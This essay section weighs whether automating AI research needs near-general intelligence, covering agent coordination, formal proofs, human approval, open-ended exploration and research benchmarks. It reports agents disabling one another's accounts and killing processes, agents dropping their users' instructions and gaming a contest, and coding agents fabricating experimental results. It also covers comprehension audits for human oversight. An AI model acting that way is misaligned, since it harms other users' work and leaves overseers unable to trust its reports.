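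Human groups make the mistake of talking mostly about what everyone already knows. In a laboratory, a failed experiment that only one researcher knows about might therefore never change the plan. Replacing the researchers with copies of a model would remove office politics, but the copy that ran the failed experiment would still have to persuade the others to change the plan.

### When agents depend on one another's work

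The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report: Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names three main ways groups of AI agents fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as price-fixing. Anthropic observed all three among its own models in 2026. Miscoordination and conflict are the more obvious problems for a research laboratory.

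Coordination matters least when the work divides into independent pieces. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialized, but an agent that missed a flaw didn't harm the others' work.

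Coordination is harder on a larger program. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With 80 agents, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were merged into the shared code, apparently because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. Giving the agents roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference, and every game was bad.

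Researchers who train a frontier model can write their code separately, but they can't work fully independently because their changes all affect the same network.

In another experiment, which resembles dividing chips among projects, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Quotas enforced by an ordinary scheduler for large clusters would prevent this. Setting the quotas is harder because judging which project deserves more takes research taste.

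Copies of a model also tend to produce the same ideas. When 30 agents started work on the game at the same time, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a compiler or a program for rendering realistic images. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. OpenAI's employees duplicated work too, but four prototypes by people with different backgrounds probably explore more possibilities than four by copies of one model. An automated laboratory would need a substitute for the variety that recruitment brings. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, where they will have different histories.

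Three agents each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

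Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence, but its results only partly support this. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so a more capable agent could do more damage first. However, more intelligent models did better on the test with scattered facts, and later models generally merged more of their work. Poor coordination in early 2026 models is therefore weak evidence about what models will be able to do a year or two later.

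### A proof by dozens of agents, then by a thousand

Teams of agents have completed their largest projects in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem by writing its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and 13 million lines of code.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents lost track of what the project had already established, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on, so an agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, which reduces the risk of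 agents overwriting one another's work. Peng directed the mathematics through occasional short messages about priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one major theorem soon.

The agents also reviewed one another's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. In one case, an agent had estimated that a lemma (an intermediate result) would take days, but another agent noticed that it depended on a theorem whose proof was expected to take months. People in laboratories have to correct one another's estimates in the same way, often with less information.

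*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing the work. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The agents stored their proofs in a shared code repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first.

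That comparison favors the larger team because its agents were repeating an existing proof and ran on a newer model. They also started with 47 lemmas from that proof and a list of 60 statements that broke the theorem into milestones. The more useful finding is that the agents could organize themselves with general tools, whereas a few months earlier Claude had needed a platform designed for the purpose.

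People played a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

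A team led from Tsinghua University had earlier formalized part of the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. Han Yangmei (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. When a case was doubtful, the system stopped and handed it to people.

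Formal proof suits teams of agents unusually well. The proof assistant Lean checks whether a proof is correct, so an agent doesn't need to know who wrote it, how careful they usually are or whether they have a stake in the result. Proving a lemma is also a self-contained task. Any agent can use the lemma after reading only its statement, and it remains true whatever the other agents do.

Results in AI research lack both advantages. A reported gain may be due to chance or a bug, and checking it can take a great deal of computing power. Even a real gain may disappear when another team changes something else, and two changes that each help on their own can produce a worse model when combined. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem also knew the goal from the start and followed a published argument, so nobody had to decide whether to abandon the project for a better one.

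The strongest evidence for coordination therefore comes from work that needs less of it than AI research does. Even so, the social side of a laboratory looks like a weak reason to call AI research AI-complete. An automated laboratory could drop much of it, and ordinary software can handle some of the rest. The hard part that remains is mostly deciding which evidence to trust and which project to favour, which is largely a problem of research taste. An agent could have good research taste and still know little about managing people.

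### Approval that people choose to keep

Accountability for a release differs from the other items in the table because a more capable AI would not necessarily take it over. A company may require a person to approve every large training run even after its models make such decisions better than its staff. This rule would keep the research from being fully automated, but the company could drop it without any technical advance, so it is not evidence that AI research needs near-general intelligence.

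OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system partly because they are responsible for the outcome and partly, presumably, because they don't yet trust a model to decide. One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the company would hand over the decision if tests showed that the model decided better. If it would, the staff are making up for an ability the model lacks.

Requiring a person to sign off on AI research is easy, but making sure that person understands it takes more work. In a 2024 statement, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers, said that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval is meaningless if the person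 giving it doesn't understand the work. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff now have little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output. The researcher thinks people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directs a piece of work and accepts its results should remain accountable for all of it, however much AI did. Independent auditors would pick a contribution, such as a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible, who could not use AI during the meeting. If nobody could explain the important parts, work on that contribution would stop until somebody could. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. It is unclear what would make an AI agent more careful in this way, since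 it has no job or reputation to lose.

Better coordination among agents can make it more important to settle who has authority. In several of the programming-language conflicts, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its version. It won, and the other two handed over the program. The dispute ended peacefully, but two agents had abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

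## Whether research needs open-ended exploration and new ideas

The last candidate requirement is the ability to explore without knowing beforehand what to look for. Critics argue that AI research keeps needing new ideas, that no fixed score can guide the search for them, and that a system able to find them on its own would be close to generally intelligent.

### Output that stays novel and learnable

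*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. In one of the paper's examples, the system is a research laboratory and the observer is a student elsewhere who reads its papers in order. Let *L(t, T)* be the student's expected error in predicting paper *T* after reading the first *t* papers.

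- **Novelty:** however far the student has read, and whichever later paper *T* we pick, a still later paper *T′* is harder to predict, so *L(t, T′) > L(t, T)*.
- **Learnability:** reading further makes any given later paper easier to predict, so *L(t′, T) < L(t, T)* when *t′* is greater than *t*.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because the viewer soon learns how the dots are distributed and later pictures become no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television instead keeps switching to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise, every switch is a surprise, but it fails the second condition because the earlier patterns don't help the viewer predict the next one.

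Whether a process is open-ended depends on who observes it. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it, and a far more knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it. An automated laboratory could therefore stop being open-ended for people if they could no longer follow its work, even while another AI still learned from it.

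The paper's title claims that a superhuman general intelligence must be open-ended. This doesn't support the critics, because it doesn't imply that an open-ended system must be general. The paper's own counterexample is AlphaGo, which could only play Go but kept producing strategies during training that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the rules of the game, which keep the search small. Science has no such rules, and they doubt that this kind of self-play could lead to discoveries that combine distant fields.

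They also argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because a model trained once on a fixed body of text can't keep surprising an observer who has learned what that text is like. They allowed for exceptions, such as a model that recombines ideas and checks the results against an outside measure. This is now routine for agents that run experiments, so the argument applies less to an automated laboratory than to a model on its own.

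### Why aiming at a discovery can fail

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Questioning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards new ideas often backfires, because the stepping stones to a great discovery tend to look unrelated to it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers.

The argument grew out of experiments with simulated robots. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze with dead ends close to the goal. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, the search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as selecting robots at random (4 of 40). When they instead ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where no earlier robot had, this "novelty search" solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

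The result depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always find somewhere new in the empty space outside. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

Novelty search is a simple program, so exploring without a goal doesn't in itself take general intelligence. But research is more like the open maze, because anyone can produce endless new variations that teach nobody anything. Research also requires recognizing which variations might lead to useful results, which is much closer to the research taste discussed earlier.

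Stanley and Lehman's claim is also limited, because objectives still make good sense when the goal is only one stepping stone away, according to FoAM's notes on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the book that contains their chapter. Much of a frontier lab's work has goals this close.

### Three kinds of new idea

People also mean different things by a new idea. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

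- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploratory** creativity searches within an accepted style or theory and finds out what its rules allow.
- **Transformational** creativity changes one of those rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a new branch of chemistry.

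In AI research, training a language model with reinforcement learning combines two known methods, and testing a hundred learning-rate schedules is exploration. The Transformer was closer to a transformation. The leading language networks before it, called LSTMs, read text one token at a time, and the Transformer dropped that rule.

Boden points out that most professional scientists and artists explore, and that even Mozart and the discoverers of DNA's structure did so most of the time. She also thought combination was the hardest kind for computers, because it draws on a lifetime's store of associations, which no program then had. Language models have since acquired a very large store, so this is probably no longer the main obstacle. Critics of the one-threshold argument now doubt that AI can manage transformation.

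### The reply that most progress is incremental

The critics argue that AI research can't continue for long without transformational ideas, and that a search that rewards better scores will tend to miss these ideas because their first versions may score badly. They also argue that choosing ideas well without a score takes a broad sense of what is interesting and possible, which is a large part of general intelligence.

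Clark disputes the first premise, asking whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or like building with Lego. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again. An AI that could only do this would still improve itself, though more slowly than one with original insights.

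Anthropic gives the same reply. It counts the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) among the few real breakthroughs, and says such ideas "arrive years apart". But it also says it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce an AI able to choose its own problems. In one of its scenarios, progress stalls and only a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, could restart it.

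### Where the efficiency gains came from

How much breakthroughs contribute is a separate question from how often they happen. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, meaning that a developer in 2023 needed one 22,000th of the computation to reach the same result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

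In one study, researchers removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped: multiplying the separate figures predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending these curves to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

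| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

One new design accounts for most of the reconstructed progress, which is evidence against the view that breakthroughs hardly matter. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding fundamentally new designs.

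The second row of the table supports Clark's view, though. Developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of training text because they followed a scaling law that researchers had fitted to small models. A more careful study corrected the law. AI could plausibly do this kind of in-paradigm research. The Transformer's gain also kept growing for years after its invention, as developers used more computing power.

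The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of computation. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out gains from better data and reinforcement learning.

Data seems to have been important once the Transformer was in place. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's model design with each year's text collection from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Much of the data work was filtering web pages and checking whether a model trained on the result did better, which automated researchers could do by trial and error. But Patel and Han caution that design work mattered mainly because it made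 much larger training runs possible, which they can't test with small models.

Progress since then has included both kinds. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up, after which changes in method began to matter more. Reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance, which gave the training something to reward. Years of incremental work had made this apparent breakthrough possible.

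The historical record supports the reply up to a point. Every frontier model still uses the Transformer, which dates from 2017, so nine years of rapid progress have not required a replacement. But according to the one-threshold argument, automated researchers would make a decade of progress in a year or less. If breakthroughs have been necessary every ten years or so, the next one could be needed within that first year. An AI limited to incremental work might then quickly use up the available improvements and stall.

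The gains may also have depended on growing computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

*C = min(A, T) × T*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training computation. Better algorithms raise capability only while *A* is below *T*, so once *A* reaches *T*, even a much better method would add little capability until the developer had more chips. The paper also suggests another possible explanation of Gundlach's results, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

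### Automating the current paradigm and then getting stuck

Some participants in online debates about AI timelines accept much of what Clark says but not the one-threshold argument. They think current models can automate research within the current paradigm, because so much of it consists of recombining known techniques to reduce a measurable error. But they expect the paradigm to fall short of general intelligence, and automated researchers to reach its limit very quickly and stop there.

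This view implies that AI research, as laboratories now practise it, is easier than the critics say. It is instead an objection to the later steps of the one-threshold argument, since automating the research would no longer guarantee that everything else follows. The automated researchers might still help people find the next paradigm, in which case the stall could be short.

AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, is a small precedent for such a limit. It kept acquiring new skills for about a month and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited variety of the world and the size of the agent's network. With a larger network and a more varied world, AdA would have kept improving for longer, and a frontier lab can supply both if it has enough chips.

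This view is hard to test because people disagree about where a paradigm ends. Boden concedes that there is no sharp boundary between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Someone who counts reinforcement learning on language models as a new paradigm will conclude that paradigms change every few years, while someone who counts it as a refinement will say that the current paradigm has already outlasted several predictions of its limits, including Hughes and colleagues' own expectation in 2024 that scaling on passively collected data would soon stop yielding gains.

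### AI research ideas before and after testing

Researchers first tested whether AI could produce novel ideas by asking experts to rate them. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas for each of several topics in language processing, remove the duplicates and rank the rest. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct. Experts who did not know where the ideas came from still rated the AI's selected ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

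The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si and colleagues, 2025), tested whether these ideas led to better research. Forty-three researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or the AI, and other experts reviewed the results. The AI ideas' overall rating fell by 1.98 points and the human ideas' by 0.63, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective (6.00 against 4.83). Afterwards, the AI ideas scored slightly lower on effectiveness (4.13 against 4.78), but this difference was not statistically significant.

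Novelty ratings fell too, by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and almost nothing for the human ones. Reviewers who saw only the proposal had to guess at much that the experiments later settled, and they apparently guessed too generously when the AI had written it. An automated laboratory that selected ideas by how new they sounded would make the same mistake. Having a model judge the ideas might not help, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers attend less to novelty than experts do.

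Those ideas came from a 2024 model that could not run an experiment and revise its proposal. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the best one now outperforms experts on TasteVal. However, IdeaTaste's reviewers still rated AI proposals as less likely to succeed than human papers.

Repetition also looks more like a practical problem than a fixed limit. Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied ideas for cheap products for college students. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but less varied ones than people did. Pooling ideas from different companies' models, or prompting a model with different personas and constraints, closed most of the gap. Product ideas are much easier to vary than research programmes, but a laboratory could use the same methods to make its agents' proposals more varied.

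### Evolutionary search with a language model

Evolutionary systems use a model to generate suggestions and a test to select which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is one such system.

1. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. The system picks an earlier version from a database and shows it to a language model along with some other good versions.
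3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The system saves promising versions, keeping a variety of them, and returns to step 2.

This loop found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method people had used since 1969. It also sped up code used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1 percent.

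The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the idea to the agent itself. An agent edits its own code, the system tests the edited agent on programming problems, and any version that works joins an archive. Weaker versions stay available as starting points because, as Stanley and Lehman would predict, a change that helps little now may make a better one possible later. The agents' score on a set of SWE-Bench problems rose from 20 to 50 percent, and versions of the system without the archive did worse. The underlying language model never changed, so all the gain came from better scaffolding.

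Both systems explore without general intelligence beyond that of the language model. But people chose the score in each case, and neither system could have decided that the benchmark was no longer worth improving on.

### Proofs of old problems and the choice of new ones

When Clark wrote in May 2026, the evidence from mathematics was thin. A team had given a Gemini model about 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced 13 solutions, and the team considered one of them mildly interesting. Clark also saw a weak sign against machine creativity in the fact that nothing more impressive had followed Move 37, an AlphaGo move that astonished professional players in 2016.

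Much more impressive results followed within months. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was found with AI and appeared in November 2026. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). It shows that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices can be done in about *n*^2.25 steps but no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

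A system that only recombined expert opinion would have kept trying to prove the wrong answer. These results contain new ideas by any ordinary standard, so it is no longer plausible that AI can only refine what people already know. This weakens the critics' argument considerably, because they had treated originality as a single ability that machines lacked.

But people had posed both problems. A famous open problem comes with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, and generations of mathematicians have judged it worth solving. A new neural network design has neither. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best designs may look unremarkable, or even worse than existing designs, in small experiments, so a researcher may have to use many chips before learning whether the idea is good.

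The skills of solving problems and posing them partly overlap. Anyone working on a long proof has to invent intermediate statements and decide which are worth proving, as the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did on a smaller scale. Important questions can also arise as by-products of other work. Riemann stated his hypothesis in a paper about counting primes and put aside the search for a proof after a few attempts, because he did not need it for that paper. The Transformer came out of work on translation. Other people later recognized the importance of both beyond the problems that had led to them.

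An AI that could solve any problem it was given might produce the next paradigm while working on an ordinary one, such as training a model to the same standard with a tenth of the computation. People would only have to choose the problem and recognize what the solution was useful for, but full automation would require AI to do both of these too. The best evidence that it can would be a question that an AI raised on its own and that other researchers then found worth years of work. The systems that might raise such a question are less than a year old, so there has been little time for this evidence to appear.

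## Where AI agents fail on open-ended machine learning research

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small neural network and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A researcher with a week would presumably get further, so the test doesn't establish exactly how far ahead the model is.

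Models have also become good at repeating other people's research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later.

Both tests give the agent a goal, and a program can check its answer. Agents' results are much less consistent when they have to decide for themselves what counts as success. These failures support the claim that AI research needs near-general intelligence only if they come from a lack of general ability. They may instead come from a lack of feedback in training, in which case a developer might fix them through training without making the model much better at other jobs.

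### RE-Bench and METR's older tasks

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, was an early comparison of agents and people on machine learning research. It had seven open-ended engineering problems, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents, because they made better use of the extra time. Agents have improved greatly since then. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on RE-Bench that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut its estimated time horizon by 40 percent. METR thinks those scores are legitimate.

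RE-Bench became part of the larger set of tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons, a measure introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

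Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *β* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 75 percent of nine-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

Tasks of similar length evidently vary a good deal in how hard they are for AI agents, which the curve doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

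METR's timings also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

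### The November 2026 update

In November, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with some that no program can score. The 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time mentioned earlier come from this update, by Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR had estimated in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

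The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as individuals typically differ. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

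The same multiple of human time also represents a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But this can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

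METR's tasks that no program can score test kinds of judgment that are relevant to AI research. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that the ratings have improved. Models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need before using an evaluation in its own work, since a well-built evaluation can still measure something that nobody needs to know.

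Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR (2026) included a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The test is a set of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Researchers need to judge such arguments when no affordable experiment can settle a question, such as whether a small test is a good model of a larger problem. But people also disagree about philosophical arguments, so a model may lose marks for disagreeing with the raters even if it reasons well.

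Results like these take a lot of work to collect because people have to read every answer. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, even on software tasks.

Companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80 percent success, time horizons based on METR's results are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. Naam had to infer the METR-based horizons from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would make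 progress look slower. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that METR's time horizons reflect performance on well-specified tasks much better than on everyday laboratory work.

### Agents that run whole projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which Claude agents carried out a research project from start to finish. Their problem came from AI safety, where people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To imitate this, researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one and see how much of the strong model's ability survives. The usual score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

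*gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)*

The best possible score is the strong model's score when researchers train it on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the best possible score is 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings, while people only chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers, so the comparison doesn't measure skill per hour. Still, a laboratory could easily afford the agents' hours, at a little over $20 each.

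The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. This matters because laboratories rely heavily on small experiments. The scoring did not reward agents for considering whether their methods would work elsewhere. The two researchers' methods might also have failed at production scale, but a good researcher would be expected to consider that possibility.

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had METR test it on a machine learning problem whose solution was unpublished, so the model could not have read the answer. METR counted how many of the solution's five key insights the model rediscovered. Mythos Preview found four, and Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement those four insights. According to the reference page *METR*, the testers noted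 that the model had little judgment about which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a tight time limit kept it from finding the fifth insight.

Mythos Preview might have done better without the time limit. But METR cautioned that the problem may have been especially easy to verify, with a clear goal and quick feedback. Whoever chose the problem also knew there was something to find, which a researcher starting a new project does not.

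Earlier agents did worse on a similar test. ResearchGym (2026) took five well-regarded conference papers, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to invent one that beat the existing methods. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in only one of 15 attempts and completed about a quarter of the smaller tasks. In one run, however, it outperformed the original paper's method. An agent that usually fails but occasionally does this is still useful to a laboratory that can run many attempts and reliably test which one is good.

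Peer review is a weaker test of AI-written research than it may seem. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organizers' agreement. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned. But Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger batch, and workshops accept a far larger share of papers than the main conference does. The company judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

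MLR-Bench (2025) tested agents on 201 research topics from machine learning workshops. The models produced coherent ideas and well-organized papers, but in about 80 percent of cases the coding agent's experimental results were fabricated or invalid. A convincing paper is therefore poor evidence that an AI did the research it describes, and reviewers rarely rerun the experiments to check.

Throughout 2026, METR doubted that AI models could fully automate AI research. In June, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still unlikely to be capable of full automation.

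### Weak tests and overconfident conclusions

Mythos Preview tested its hypotheses too little on METR's unpublished problem. Another Claude model had the same weakness in TasteVal, where it rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

AI agents' failure to check early results seems to come mainly from a lack of feedback. A developer could train models to check by building thousands of small research problems with misleading early results and rewarding a model only when its final claim holds up in a large repeat experiment. This skill is also fairly specific, since a person can be careful about random variation in training runs without knowing anything about law or sales.

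Training might also reduce overconfidence when an experiment can eventually settle whether a model's conclusion is true. The model can state how likely it thinks the conclusion is, and the developer can reward it for being right as often as it expects. For example, about eight of every ten claims it rates 80 percent likely should turn out to be true. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym tended to trust weak hypotheses too much, which this kind of training might correct.

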